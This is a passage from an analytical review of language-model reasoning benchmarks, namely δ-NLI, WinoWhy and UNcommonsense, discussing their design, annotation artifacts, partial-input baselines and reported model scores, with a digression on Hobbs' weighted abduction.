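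Brahman, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision*, found evidence of this difference in the data. They trained a model to judge whether a premise implies or contradicts a hypothesis, then added the update to the premise. When they counted "implies" as a strengthener and "contradicts" as a weakener, the label was right only 64% of the time. The model probably misjudged some cases, but as Brahman and colleagues point out, an update can weaken a hypothesis without making it unlikely, or strengthen it without making it likely. A more recent benchmark, *DERELAB* (2026), tests separately whether a conclusion still holds and whether the update strengthened or weakened it.

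Rival hypotheses do affect the condition indirectly, because P(U|not-H, C) is an average over all the other things that might be true, weighted by how likely each one is. Backpacks count against the farmer hypothesis mainly because hikers carry them and hikers are common on hills. A careful reasoner would think of the hikers, but a model could also get the item right just by associating pitchforks with farming and backpacks with walking.

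### The scores in 2020 and the missing premise

Rudinger and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of RoBERTa, and then repeated the training with parts of each item removed.

| Solver | SNLI | ATOMIC | Social norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 50.3% | 50.5% | 51.6% |
| RoBERTa, update only | 65.1% | 65.2% | 71.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis and update | 79.7% | 77.7% | 86.2% |
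| RoBERTa, full input | 81.6% | 78.3% | same as above |
| People | 83.6% | 78.2% | 87.6% |

Given only the update, RoBERTa scored about 15 to 20 points higher than always guessing the most common label. The update alone should not reveal the label, since the same sentence can strengthen one hypothesis and weaken another, and Rudinger and colleagues take the result as a sign of annotation artifacts. Adding the hypothesis raised accuracy by a further 12 to 15 points, and adding the premise as well raised it by only 1.9 points on SNLI and 0.6 on ATOMIC.

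The human scores probably understate how well people judge the evidence. They nearly equal the average of the confirmation rates for strengtheners and weakeners, so they probably come from the same ratings. If so, an update counted as an error whenever the raters disagreed or chose neutral, while a model always has to pick a side and gets some of those updates right by luck. When raters agreed on a direction, they matched the label about 93% of the time for SNLI, 92% for ATOMIC and 97% for the social norms. A model that scores above 83.6% on SNLI therefore may not judge evidence better than people do.

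Rudinger and colleagues defend the items against the criticism that their premises are unnecessary. In the textbook example of defeasible reasoning, the premise that Tweety is a bird gives us reason to believe the hypothesis that Tweety probably flies. Once we learn that Tweety is a penguin, we can reject the hypothesis without remembering the premise, which the update already implies.

The likelihood condition supports this defence. The premise affects the label only if it changes whether the update is more likely with the hypothesis or without it. Pitchforks, for example, are evidence that people are farmers whether they are on a hill or almost anywhere else. A high score without the premise can therefore come from sound reasoning about the other two sentences, but it also means that most items do not test whether a model can fit evidence into a particular situation.

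### Writing an update instead of labelling one

The researchers preferred a second task, in which the model writes a strengthener or weakener. They compared this to thinking like a skeptic, who must think of a possible weakness in a claim, not just recognize one. The task is also less open to artifacts, because the model can't get a good rating by spotting the workers' habits. Workers judged whether each generated update had the intended effect.

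| Writer | SNLI | ATOMIC | Social norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 38.2% | 30.2% | 34.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, without the premise | 53.5% | 60.3% | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 64.4% | 61.9% | 68.2% |
| People | 83.5% | 78.3% | 86.6% |

Here the premise added 11 points on SNLI, but still less than 2 on ATOMIC. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that this is because SNLI's captions describe more specific situations. They also had people judge updates that GPT-2 had generated for SNLI without the premise in its input. Of these, 12.4% seemed right to people who saw only the hypothesis but wrong to people who also saw the premise.

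The premise matters more when writing an update than when labelling one because the writer has to avoid contradicting it. "They are sitting in an office" would weaken the claim that two men are farmers, but it contradicts a premise that puts them on a hillside. In the labelling task, workers have already ensured that the update fits the premise, so the model doesn't have to. The writing results show that the premise constrains what counts as a good update, but they don't show that a model needs the premise to label one.

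The models of 2020 also had trouble controlling whether the sentences they generated strengthened or weakened a hypothesis. For the same SNLI hypothesis, BART's five best strengtheners and five best weakeners had at least one sentence in common 99% of the time, and GPT-2's did 34% of the time. This overlap is an error because a sentence can't make the same hypothesis both more and less likely.

### Whether models ignore what they could ignore

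If a model can score 65% from the update alone, a model that sees everything might still rely on the update and ignore the rest. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on the SNLI part of δ-NLI:

1. They selected test items that an update-only RoBERTa had labelled correctly, or that a simple classifier based on short word sequences had. These are the items most likely to contain artifacts.
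2. They rewrote the hypothesis so that the right label flipped, and left the premise and the update alone.
3. They gave the new items to a RoBERTa that saw the full input, without retraining it.

In one item, an audience is listening to a concert in the dark, and the update is that blackout curtains cover the windows. This weakens the original hypothesis that the concert is at night, when the curtains would be unnecessary, but strengthens the edited hypothesis that it is during the day. A model that relied only on the wording of the update would give the same answer for both hypotheses.

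Srikanth and Rudinger edited 300 items in this way, half in each direction. The full-input model got 75% of the new weakeners and 76% of the new strengtheners right. The word-based classifier got only 24.3% right even with the full input, so simple word patterns could not have produced the higher score. On a small group of items, the full-input model kept its old answer with high confidence, which the researchers attribute to artifacts that don't depend on particular words. They conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a sign that a model might be ignoring context, but doesn't prove that it is.

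Their edits to the δ-NLI items changed the hypothesis but never the premise. The edits show that RoBERTa relates the update to the hypothesis, which answers the concern raised by the 65.1% baseline. They don't address the concern raised by the 79.7% baseline, which was given the update and the hypothesis but not the premise. Testing whether RoBERTa also uses the premise would require editing the premise until the label flipped. For example, the blackout curtains would tell us much less about the time of day if the premise said that the concert was in a cinema.

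### Breaking a hypothesis into parts

By 2025, several models had passed the human score on the SNLI part. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, asked whether these models understood the situations by splitting each hypothesis into "atoms", the separate facts that it states. One premise describes a green trash truck in the road and a person sweeping the sidewalk. The hypothesis is that the garbage man is sweeping up where the can spilled, and the update is that the person is wearing a city uniform. On a scale from −2 (strongly weakens) to +2 (strongly strengthens), the update has these effects:

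- The person is a garbage man: +2
- The person is sweeping up a spill: +2
- The can has spilled: +1
- There is a can: 0

An update can also make one atom more likely and another less likely. Learning that a sculptor has just struck the granite for the first time makes it less likely that he is trying to finish his work, but slightly more likely that the work is a sculpture. The label for the whole hypothesis depends on how these effects balance. Srikanth and Rudinger call an atom critical if the update moves it most strongly in the direction of the overall label.

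A language model generated the atoms, another model and one of the researchers removed the invalid ones, and the same researcher labelled the rest. The prompts for the general-purpose models included ten worked examples, while RoBERTa and DeBERTa were fine-tuned on δ-NLI.

| Solver | Whole items | All atoms | Critical atoms | Whole items whose critical atoms the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
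| GPT-4o | 92.6% | 77.2% | 83.5% | 75.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 91.1% | 87.4% | 91.5% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.0% | 73.8% | 81.9% | 64.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.4% | 83.4% | 87.8% | 44.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 66.4% |
| People | 83.6% | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.5% | 66.1% | 76.4% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.1% | 65.3% | 77.0% | 45.9% |

The two fine-tuned models were scored only on atoms that the update affected, because their training data had no neutral label. Their atom scores therefore can't be compared directly with the other atom scores.

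When GPT-4o misjudged the critical part of a hypothesis, it still labelled the whole hypothesis correctly about three times out of four. Srikanth and Rudinger think this casts doubt on its reasoning. Part of the mismatch may come from the answer options, though. GPT-4o could say that an update had no effect on a part of the hypothesis, but it had to say whether the update strengthened or weakened the whole. A model that detects a slight effect might reasonably answer "none" for the part and still choose the correct label for the whole.

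The atoms also show how much the test set repeats itself. Its 1,761 items with valid atoms rest on only 349 different critical atoms. In 21 items, for example, the critical fact is that someone's companions are friends. Srikanth and Rudinger grouped items that share a critical atom and measured how consistently each model got them right or wrong, adapting an earlier measure that used paraphrases of an item. If θ is a model's accuracy within a group, the consistency score is the average over groups of

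θ² + (1 − θ)²

This is the chance that two items drawn from the group are both right or both wrong. GPT-4o scored 88.7%. A model with 92.6% accuracy in every group would get 0.926² + 0.074², or 86.3%, so most of this score reflects GPT-4o's high accuracy. Some models still judged similar cases differently. All the models accepted that people who can touch the top of a train are probably tall, but several missed the same conclusion about hikers whose long legs let them step across several logs at once.

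### How far the probabilities move

A model that can name the direction of an update doesn't necessarily have well-ordered probabilities. In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models estimate the probability of a hypothesis separately in each situation, and checked whether the estimates followed the order the labels require. Without training on the task, GPT-4o and a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 scored between 75% and 77% on SNLI and between 69% and 71% on ATOMIC. These scores are well below GPT-4o's 92.6% for naming the direction, although the worked examples in Srikanth and Rudinger's prompt may account for some of the difference. A 14-billion-parameter model that Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained to estimate probabilities, partly on δ-NLI itself, reached 88.9% on SNLI and 87.6% on ATOMIC.

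Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured the size of the movement as well as its direction. The study used up to 240 SNLI pairs, each with one strengthener and one weakener. Jhang left out ATOMIC because most of its hypotheses are template fragments, and the social norms because they have no premise. Each model gave the probability of the hypothesis before the update (p₀), after the strengthener (pₛ) and after the weakener (p_w), each time in a fresh conversation. The average movement in the labelled direction is

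½ [(pₛ − p₀) + (p₀ − p_w)] = ½ (pₛ − p_w)

If a strengthener raises a hypothesis from 50% to 80% and a weakener lowers it to 40%, for example, the average movement is 20 points. In October 2026, Jhang reported averages between 16.1 and 28.9 points for 15 model set-ups. Here are five of them:

| Model | Average movement | Right direction | Wrong direction | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 points | 54.6% | 16.3% | 29.2% |
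| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 points | 65.8% | 14.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 points | 82.5% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 points | 84.6% | 7.9% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 points | 84.6% | 5.0% | 10.4% |

These percentages count an unchanged probability as a miss, so they are not classification accuracies. Probabilities can stay the same because models tend to give round numbers, and a model that starts at 100% can't go any higher. When the probability did change, it moved in the right direction 90% to 94% of the time for the three newer models in the table. Jhang also had the models give five weighted estimates instead of one. Going by the estimate with the most weight, four set-ups of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with the labels on 95.8% to 96.7% of pairs. This is an easier test, since it only compares the probability after the strengthener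 with the probability after the weakener. For the original two-way choice, Jhang still cites GPT-4o's 92.6%.

These scores leave little room for improvement. In the original validation, raters reversed the label on about 6% of the SNLI updates. Jhang judged 20 more updates without seeing their labels and matched the label on 17. Some test items may also have leaked into the models' training text, because the dataset has been public since 2020.

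Jhang also changed the words that introduced the update from "Here is something else you learned" to "Someone said that". This reduced the average movement in 14 of the 15 set-ups, 13 of them by a statistically significant amount. In the likelihood condition, the evidence is now that a person made a statement, which can happen whether or not the statement is true. In one item about college football players, a Gemma model lowered the probability of the hypothesis from 80% to 0% when the update, in the original wording, was that the players were all ten years old. With "Someone said that", the model raised the probability to 100%.

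These results don't show whether the models adjust their probabilities by the right amount. The labels record only whether an update strengthens or weakens the hypothesis, so a rise from 50% to 51% matches a strengthener label as well as a rise from 50% to 95%. Jhang therefore doesn't claim that the models react too much or too little. To judge that, researchers would need people's probabilities before and after the same updates.

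### Evidence for a hypothesis or an explanation of a fact

δ-NLI is arguably abductive because the hypothesis often explains the update. The men being farmers, for example, would explain their pitchforks, which fits Peirce's schema. The likelihood condition also compares the hypothesis with its negation. On this reading, the update is the outcome to be explained, and the model judges whether the hypothesis explains it better than the alternatives do on average.

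But the label doesn't depend on which sentence explains which. Landing on laundry weakens the hypothesis that the glass broke, and the laundry would explain the glass's survival rather than be explained by it. The parents' abuse describes a case to which the norm of respecting one's parents may not apply, rather than giving evidence about a hidden fact. A strengthener is a reason to believe the hypothesis in Hempel's sense, which can be an effect of the hypothesis, a cause of it or just a sign that usually goes with it. The task requires a model to recognize the support but not to identify which of these kinds it is.

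Some ATOMIC items are closer to abduction because the hypothesis explains the premise. In one, PersonX has a pool party, and the hypothesis is "Because PersonX wanted to hangout with friends". The strengthener is that it was PersonX's birthday. The weakener is that PersonX was having a family reunion, which supplies a rival explanation for the party. Jhang's paper opens with a similar case, in which wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby.

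Even in these items, the model is told that the reunion took place and judges whether this strengthens or weakens the explanation about the friends. It doesn't choose between the two explanations. The hypothesis is already given and the update tests it, which Peirce assigned to a later stage of inquiry than abduction. Many of the ATOMIC hypotheses also don't explain the premise. Rudinger and colleagues used six of ATOMIC's relations, including what PersonX does next, how PersonX feels afterwards and how others see PersonX. For example, buying cat litter is a result of adopting a cat, so it can't explain the adoption.

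Under Zhao and colleagues' broad definition of an outcome, the hypothesis could still count as the outcome and the update as its explanation. The drawback, as with Sen-Making, is that nobody has observed the outcome, in this case that the men are farmers. Rudinger and colleagues describe abduction as a related reasoning task and suggest modelling the two together as future work.

*Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) introduces a variant that comes closer to abduction. It treats two seemingly contradictory sentences as observations and has a model write a third that reconciles them. In δ-NLI, "The glass was made of durable material" is a weakener because it makes it less likely that the falling glass broke. But if we already know that the glass fell and didn't break, the same sentence explains why.

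## WinoWhy: choosing the reason behind a pronoun's reference

Each WinoWhy item contains a short text with an ambiguous pronoun, the pronoun's correct referent, and a proposed reason for that reference. The model judges whether the reason is plausible. For example, in "The fish ate the worm. It was hungry," "it" refers to the fish, and one reason people accepted was that hungry things tend to eat.

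Models had become good at working out what such pronouns refer to. Zhang, Zhao and Song (2020) built *WinoWhy* to find out whether the models had the everyday knowledge that people use for this or were exploiting statistical patterns in the wording.

### The Winograd schema

The texts come from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of commonsense reasoning that Hector Levesque and colleagues described in 2012. A Winograd schema is a pair of texts that differ by only a word or two, with the change reversing the answer:

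- The fish ate the worm. It was hungry. ("It" is the fish.)
- The fish ate the worm. It was tasty. ("It" is the worm.)

A model that always picks the first animal gets one twin right and the other wrong. The texts must also sound natural, and common word pairings must not reveal the answer. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) describes how hard it was to write such texts. One attempt was "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite", followed by either "foolish" or "worthless". It failed because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book".

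The collection therefore stayed small, and WinoWhy uses a version with 273 questions. Other researchers found that simple word associations still solve 37 of them. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees.

In 2011, programs scored little better than 50% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, compared with about 95% for people. Researchers suggested early on that programs should also have to explain their answers, but the challenge's designers saw no clear way to grade explanations. In 2022, they called a high score alone "weak and unconvincing proof" of commonsense reasoning, but thought that if they had required explanations, they would probably be writing about how hard those were to judge. WinoWhy avoids this problem by supplying the reasons and having the model accept or reject them.

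### Fifteen reasons per question

Zhang and colleagues asked five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to explain each answer, which produced 1,365 reasons. They then gave every question three sets of five candidates:

- The reasons that people wrote for that question.
- The reasons that people wrote for its twin.
- Continuations by GPT-2 of a prompt such as "The fish ate the worm. It was hungry. It refers to fish because".

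This makes 15 candidates for each of 273 questions, or 4,095 in total. Here is one from each source for the hungry fish:

| Source | Candidate | Label |
|---|---|---|
| People, same question | Hungry things tend to eat. | Plausible |
| People, twin question | The worm is the one being eaten. | Implausible |
| GPT-2 | "Worm" is a common name for a variety of fish. | Implausible |

A reason taken from the twin makes a good distractor because a person wrote it as a real explanation of nearly the same text. It is often true as well. For example, the worm gets eaten in both texts, but this doesn't explain what hunger has to do with the fish. Many of Sen-Making's distractors are also true but don't give the reason asked for.

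Five workers voted on whether each candidate reason was plausible, for a total of 20,475 votes. Zhang and colleagues labelled a reason positive if at least four workers accepted it and negative if at most one did. That left 1,270 positive and 1,595 negative reasons, an average of 4.7 positive and 5.8 negative per question. A model can accept any number of reasons for the same question, so it never has to pick the best one.

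### The missing 30%

The other 1,230 candidates, 30% of the total, got two or three votes out of five. Zhang and colleagues called these "acceptable" and left them out to keep a clear boundary between good and bad reasons.

One WinoWhy example uses the text "Bob paid for Charlie's college education. He is very grateful." The reason "charlie is the one who get help" got three of five votes and was dropped, while "we feel grateful for the help from others" got all five. (The paper attributes both to GPT-2, though they read like workers' answers.) The first gives the relevant fact about Charlie and the second gives the general rule, and a complete argument needs both. A model that could predict why people preferred the second would be good at judging what makes a reason convincing, but WinoWhy doesn't test this because it leaves out the first.

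Some borderline cases remain by chance. If exactly half of all people would accept a reason, five random voters will split 3–2 in either direction only 62.5% of the time. The other 37.5% of the time, the reason stays in the dataset and its label is random.

The missing 30% also conflicts with the paper's measure of agreement. Zhang and colleagues report that annotators agreed 91.49% of the time. For an earlier task in the same paper, they calculated agreement by comparing every pair of annotators. When five people split 3–2, only four of the ten possible pairs agree. Even if the voters were unanimous on every other candidate, average agreement could be no higher than

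0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 100% = 82%

They may have calculated the figure differently for the votes on reasons. Either way, the paper gives no human score on WinoWhy, and this figure can't substitute for one.

### Reasons that fit both twins

Zhang and colleagues expected a reason written for one twin to fail for the other. It usually did, with some exceptions. In one pair, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small in one twin and too large in the other. The reason "Only small objects can fit into large objects" is plausible for both.

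This reason doesn't show whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase unless it is combined with the word that differs between the texts. If "it" is too small, it must be the suitcase, and if "it" is too large, it must be the trophy. "Hungry things tend to eat" is more specific because it links "hungry" to the animal doing the eating. It would not help explain why "it" is the worm in the other text.

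The trophy reason is correctly labeled positive in both cases, but it is a weak test. A model could accept it because it is true and concerns sizes, without working out which object is too small. It would then also accept the reason in an item that named the trophy as the object that is too small. WinoWhy items always give the correct answer, so they can't detect this mistake.

A model may also be able to reject the twin's reasons with a shortcut. When the stated answer is the fish, for example, the reason "The worm is the one being eaten" mentions only the worm. A model could do fairly well by rejecting any reason that mentions only the wrong candidate. A partial-input baseline, given the answer and the reason without the text, would show how well this shortcut works, but the paper doesn't include one.

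### The scores in 2020

Zhang and colleagues first tested models not trained on the reasons. They joined each question, its answer and a candidate reason into one passage, and had the model calculate the passage's probability. They counted the model as accepting the reason if the probability was above a threshold, which they chose to give each model its best accuracy.

| Model | Schemas | Reasons |
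|---|---|---|
| Always answering "negative" | – | 55.67% |
| GPT-2, small | 53.48% | 56.37% |
| GPT-2, large | 69.23% | 55.77% |
| RoBERTa-large | 52.75% | 55.67% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 87.55% | 58.18% |

WinoGrande is a set of about 44,000 pronoun questions that online workers wrote in the style of Winograd schemas. Fine-tuning on it raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the schemas from near chance to nearly 88%, but raised its accuracy on the reasons by only 2.5 points. The fine-tuned model scored 58.18% on the reasons, which is 72 more correct answers out of 2,865 than it would have got by rejecting every reason.

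Even that comparison favors the models, because a model whose threshold is chosen for best accuracy can't score below 55.67%, the accuracy of rejecting every reason. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the questions by the kind of knowledge they require, such as knowledge about space, quantity or the properties of objects. Without training on reasons, no model reached 60% on any of these kinds.

Models did much better after training on labelled reasons. The researchers divided the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. BERT-base scored highest, at 77.77%.

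Most of the variation in accuracy between the five parts could be chance, although Zhang and colleagues thought it suggested that the trained models were sensitive to the mix of items. Each part has about 573 items, so a model with a true accuracy of 77% would show a standard deviation of about 1.8 points from sampling alone. The reported standard deviations for BERT and RoBERTa run from about 1.4 to 2.5 points. Only GPT-2 had clearly larger ones, 3.7 and 4.3, and only when the researchers split the data by reason instead of by question.

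### Right answers without understanding?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models often solved the schemas without understanding the reasons for the answers. In their view, the designers failed to remove some statistical clues, which the models learned from huge amounts of text. They also hold that fine-tuning on WinoGrande improved RoBERTa's answers to the schemas without teaching it the knowledge behind them.

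The gap between 88% and 58% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A model answers a schema by comparing the probabilities of two readings of the same text, but it judges reasons by applying one threshold to all 273 questions. A passage's probability depends heavily on its length and on how rare its words are. Suppose a model gives each word of a five-word reason a probability of 0.1 and each word of a ten-word reason 0.2. The longer reason is more predictable word for word, but its total probability is about a hundred times lower. The paper mentions no correction for length, so a model could rank good reasons above bad ones for most questions and still score close to 56% overall. Ranking the candidates within each question would have been a fairer test.

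Another complication is that GPT-2 generated some of the candidate reasons. The researchers used beam search, which looks for the continuations to which the model assigns the highest probability. GPT-2 therefore gives these reasons a high probability, though most of them are bad. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may explain the larger GPT-2's poor score. It explains less about RoBERTa, which generated none of the candidates.

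For models trained on the labels, GPT-2's involvement could make the task easier. If a model learned to recognize GPT-2's style, it could reject those candidates without judging them as reasons. Imagine a solver that spots GPT-2's writing perfectly, rejects all of it and accepts everything else. If d is the number of GPT-2's candidates with a negative label minus the number with a positive one, the solver's accuracy is

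(1,270 + d) / 2,865

It would match BERT's 77.77% if d were about 958 of the 1,365 candidates that GPT-2 wrote. A number that size is possible, since the paper describes most of GPT-2's reasons as low in quality, but it shows the votes for each source only in a chart. There is some evidence that style doesn't fully explain BERT's score. A simpler neural network, trained on the same labels but without BERT's earlier training on large amounts of text, got only 60% to 65%. If GPT-2's style were obvious, that network should have done better.

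So the 2020 scores don't show whether these models understood the reasons, but other evidence supports the researchers' suspicion more directly. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* cites Elazar and colleagues (2021), who found that models' scores on schemas dropped significantly under stricter evaluation that also corrected for artifacts and for how the models were trained. *WinoWhat* (2025) paraphrased WinoGrande's validation questions and found that every model tested did significantly worse on the new versions. Memorization of test questions had little effect on the original scores, so it probably doesn't explain the drop. A model that relied on the knowledge people use should be less affected by a change of wording.

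Even a perfect WinoWhy score wouldn't show how a model resolves pronouns, because judging a reason is a separate task. Siegel and colleagues cite experiments in which models' explanations of their own answers systematically misrepresented what had produced those answers. A model might likewise classify "hungry things tend to eat" as a valid reason, but have selected the fish because of some pattern in the wording.

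### Later scores and uses

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues tested LiPoR, their method for training without labels, on WinoWhy. The website Wizwand lists the results in *Identifying plausible explanations on WinoWhy*:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on labels | 75.04% |
| LiPoR, trained without labels | 69.88% |
| GPT-Neo, no training on the task | 59.13% |
| BART, trained without LiPoR's penalty | 55.32% |
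| GPT-3, no training on the task | 50.99% |

Wizwand ranks another version of RoBERTa first with 87.55%, but this appears to be a mistake, since RoBERTa got exactly that score on the schemas themselves in 2020 after fine-tuning on WinoGrande.

GPT-3 was far larger than any model in the 2020 study, yet it scored below the 55.67% that a model would get by rejecting every reason. LiPoR scored about 19 points higher than GPT-3 without using any labels, which suggests that near-chance scores partly reflect how researchers got judgments from the models. But LiPoR's penalty pushes a model to separate candidates into good and bad, and the model could do this using other differences between them, such as the style of the reasons GPT-2 wrote. The penalty also assumes that only one explanation is right, while WinoWhy's questions average nearly five positive reasons.

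WinoWhy is also one of the tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models released in 2022. BIG-bench tasks were mostly multiple-choice or yes-or-no. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* counts 48 tasks tagged as common sense, only one of which let models answer in their own words.

By 2024, researchers were also using such reasons to help models answer. In *Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge* (2024), a prompt labelled "WinoWhy" gives a worked example about firemen who arrived after the police "because they were coming from so far away". The example includes the reason that "they" refers to the firemen, which is that people who come from far away are more likely to arrive later. The prompt gives this reason before the model resolves a new pronoun, so the model's accuracy depends on whether it can apply similar reasoning. The model is not scored on judging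 the reason itself.

### Understanding a text as explaining it

The case for calling this abduction goes back to *Interpretation as Abduction* (Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues, 1988), which argued that interpreting a text means finding the best explanation of why its sentences would be true. Hobbs and colleagues built this idea into TACITUS, a system at the research institute SRI that interpreted reports of machinery breakdowns.

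TACITUS translates a sentence into logic and tries to prove it from its knowledge base. It can assume whatever it can't prove, but each assumption has a cost, and the set with the lowest total cost is the best interpretation. For example, if a report mentions "the compressor", assuming that an unidentified compressor exists costs $10, because "the" suggests that the reader already knows which one is meant. Statements made by a verb are usually news to the reader, so assuming them costs only $3. In the 1993 version of the paper, the researchers called this method "weighted abduction".

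The system favors interpretations in which one assumption helps to explain two parts of the text. Hobbs and colleagues' example is "The plain was reduced by erosion to its present level." Erosion lowers a landform, a plain is a flat landform, and a level is the height of something flat. Once the system treats these as facts about the same object, it follows that the plain eroded and that "its" refers to the plain, so explaining the sentence also resolves the pronoun.

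The same method can handle the fish and the worm. Suppose the system has a rule that an animal eats if it is hungry and certain other conditions hold. The paper's scheme gives each condition in a rule a weight, which is multiplied by the cost of whatever the rule explains. Assuming that the fish ate costs $3. If the two conditions each have a weight of 0.6, explaining why it ate costs more, at $1.80 for its hunger and $1.80 for the other conditions. But the text also states that something was hungry, and assuming this would normally cost another $3. If the hungry animal is the fish, the system can merge the two assumptions about hunger and count only the lower cost, $1.80.

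| Reading | Assumptions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The fish was hungry | The fish was hungry ($1.80); the other conditions for eating held ($1.80) | $3.60 |
| The worm was hungry | The fish ate the worm ($3); the worm was hungry ($3) | $6.00 |

(The rule is invented for this example, but the $3 cost and the 0.6 weights appear in the paper.)

On this account, the text is the outcome to be explained, and the two readings are the candidate explanations. Only one can be right, because the writer meant either the fish or the worm. In many αNLI items, both candidates could be true, since Sadie could want to reach the top and also almost give up on the way. The wrong reading of the schema is still consistent with the text, because a worm can be hungry too. A Winograd schema is therefore a fairly good example of inference to the best explanation, if Hobbs and colleagues are right about what interpretation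 is.

The theory of Hobbs and colleagues has to cover more than the events in a story. Suppose a text says that Ann has no children but Barbara has two sons, and then continues "Her children are in elementary school." Readers will take "her" to mean Barbara. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* points out that if the first sentence mentions Barbara's sons first and ends with Ann having no children, readers take "her" to mean Ann and then struggle with the contradiction, even though Barbara would make more sense. Hobbs and colleagues could reply that the best explanation must also account for why the writer put the words in that order. But the theory is then so broad that understanding any text counts as abduction, and the term no longer helps to distinguish a test of abduction from any other reading test.

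A high score on Winograd schemas also doesn't show that a model resolves pronouns by finding the best explanation, even if people resolve them that way. The designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge had assumed that anything able to resolve these pronouns would need commonsense knowledge and the ability to reason with it. They now consider this a mistake, since a computer may solve a problem differently from people.

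### Defending an answer already given

WinoWhy fits Hobbs and colleagues' account less well than the schemas do, because it gives the model the correct reading. The model only has to judge whether a sentence supports that reading, not choose between the fish and the worm. This is Hempel's second kind of why-question, a request for grounds for a belief.

The accepted reason, "hungry things tend to eat", is the rule that makes the fish the more plausible reading. People already know this rule, and the hypothesis they infer from the text is that the fish was hungry. A WinoWhy item therefore tests whether a model recognizes a rule that could support an inference, but not whether it can make the inference.

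Some reasons both support a reading and explain an event, as hunger explains why the fish ate and Bob's help explains why Charlie is grateful. Zhang and colleagues came across this overlap when they had workers sort the reasons by type of knowledge. They had considered a "Causal" category for cases where one event contributes to another, but removed it because workers tended to put every reason there, thinking that any reason could in some way "cause" the decision about the pronoun. The fish ate because it was hungry, but a reader chooses the fish because they know that hungry things eat. WinoWhy's labels don't separate these two kinds of cause, since the voters judged only whether a reason was plausible.

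## Three later designs: unlikely outcomes, scored explanations and a "neither" answer

A high score on αNLI is hard to interpret partly because most of its outcomes are ordinary, only the label is scored, and the model must pick one of two hypotheses. Three later studies each change one of these features. Two benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 go further by measuring how simple an explanation is and by allowing several causes to be correct at once.

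### Explaining an outcome nobody expected

Sen-Making excludes the question of why John might really have put an elephant into the fridge. *UNcommonsense Reasoning* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset of such questions. (Zhao and Chiu also worked on LiPoR.) In one item, Cameron tries sushi for the first time and dislikes it, but wants to stay and eat more. A person or a model has to write an explanation that makes this outcome likely, such as that Cameron doesn't want to disappoint a partner who was excited about sharing the meal.

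Most of the human-written outcomes were originally wrong answers in older tests. For one part of the dataset, Zhao and colleagues kept the first four sentences of each story in the ROCStories prediction test and used the wrong ending as the outcome. The other part uses SocialIQA, a multiple-choice test about social situations. GPT-3 picked the less likely of the two wrong answers to each question, and a language model turned the question and that answer into a statement. GPT-4 also wrote new improbable answers for some contexts.

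GPT-4 then rated how likely each outcome was, from 1 (least likely) to 5, and the researchers removed the few rated 4 or 5. They also removed outcomes that most workers considered impossible. The final dataset has 20,947 context-outcome pairs. GPT-4 gave a 1 or 2 to 71% of the ROCStories outcomes, compared with 21% of the outcomes in αNLG, the version of αNLI in which the model writes the hypothesis. For SocialIQA, the figure was 49% for human-written outcomes and 74% for those GPT-4 wrote.

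Unlikely outcomes make it harder to succeed just by knowing what usually happens. Let C be the context, O the outcome and h a hypothesis. The hypothesis and the outcome can't both occur more often than the outcome occurs at all, so

P(O|h, C) P(h|C) ≤ P(O|C)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone who dislikes the sushi wants to stay for more, and a 50% chance that such a person asks for the bill. Asking for the bill can then give the outcome a probability of at most 0.01 / 0.50, or 2%. Any hypothesis that is common in the context must be a poor explanation of an outcome that is rare in it. The eager partner might be present only 2% of the time but make Cameron stay 30% of the time. The product is 0.6%, which accounts for 60% of all the cases in which Cameron stays. (These numbers are invented.)

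In αNLI, by contrast, a common event is often the right answer. UNcommonsense still draws on general knowledge, such as the fact that people put up with bad food to please a partner, but the writer also has to find the unusual circumstance in which that knowledge applies.

### People's ideas and GPT-4's details

Zhao and colleagues collected explanations from 156 online workers and from GPT-4. They also had GPT-4 add detail to the workers' explanations and, as a control, to its own. Workers then compared pairs of explanations for 500 outcomes from each part of the dataset. The table shows how often they judged each kind better or worse than GPT-4's original explanation. The remaining comparisons were ties.

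| Source of the explanation | SocialIQA: better | SocialIQA: worse | ROCStories: better | ROCStories: worse | Average length (SocialIQA, ROCStories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 30.8% | 32.4% | 19.2% | 42.6% | 22 and 23 tokens |
| Workers, with detail from GPT-4 | 43.2% | 20.0% | 28.4% | 23.0% | 78 and 78 tokens |
| GPT-4, with more detail from GPT-4 | 33.8% | 21.2% | 26.4% | 28.2% | 26 and 36 tokens |

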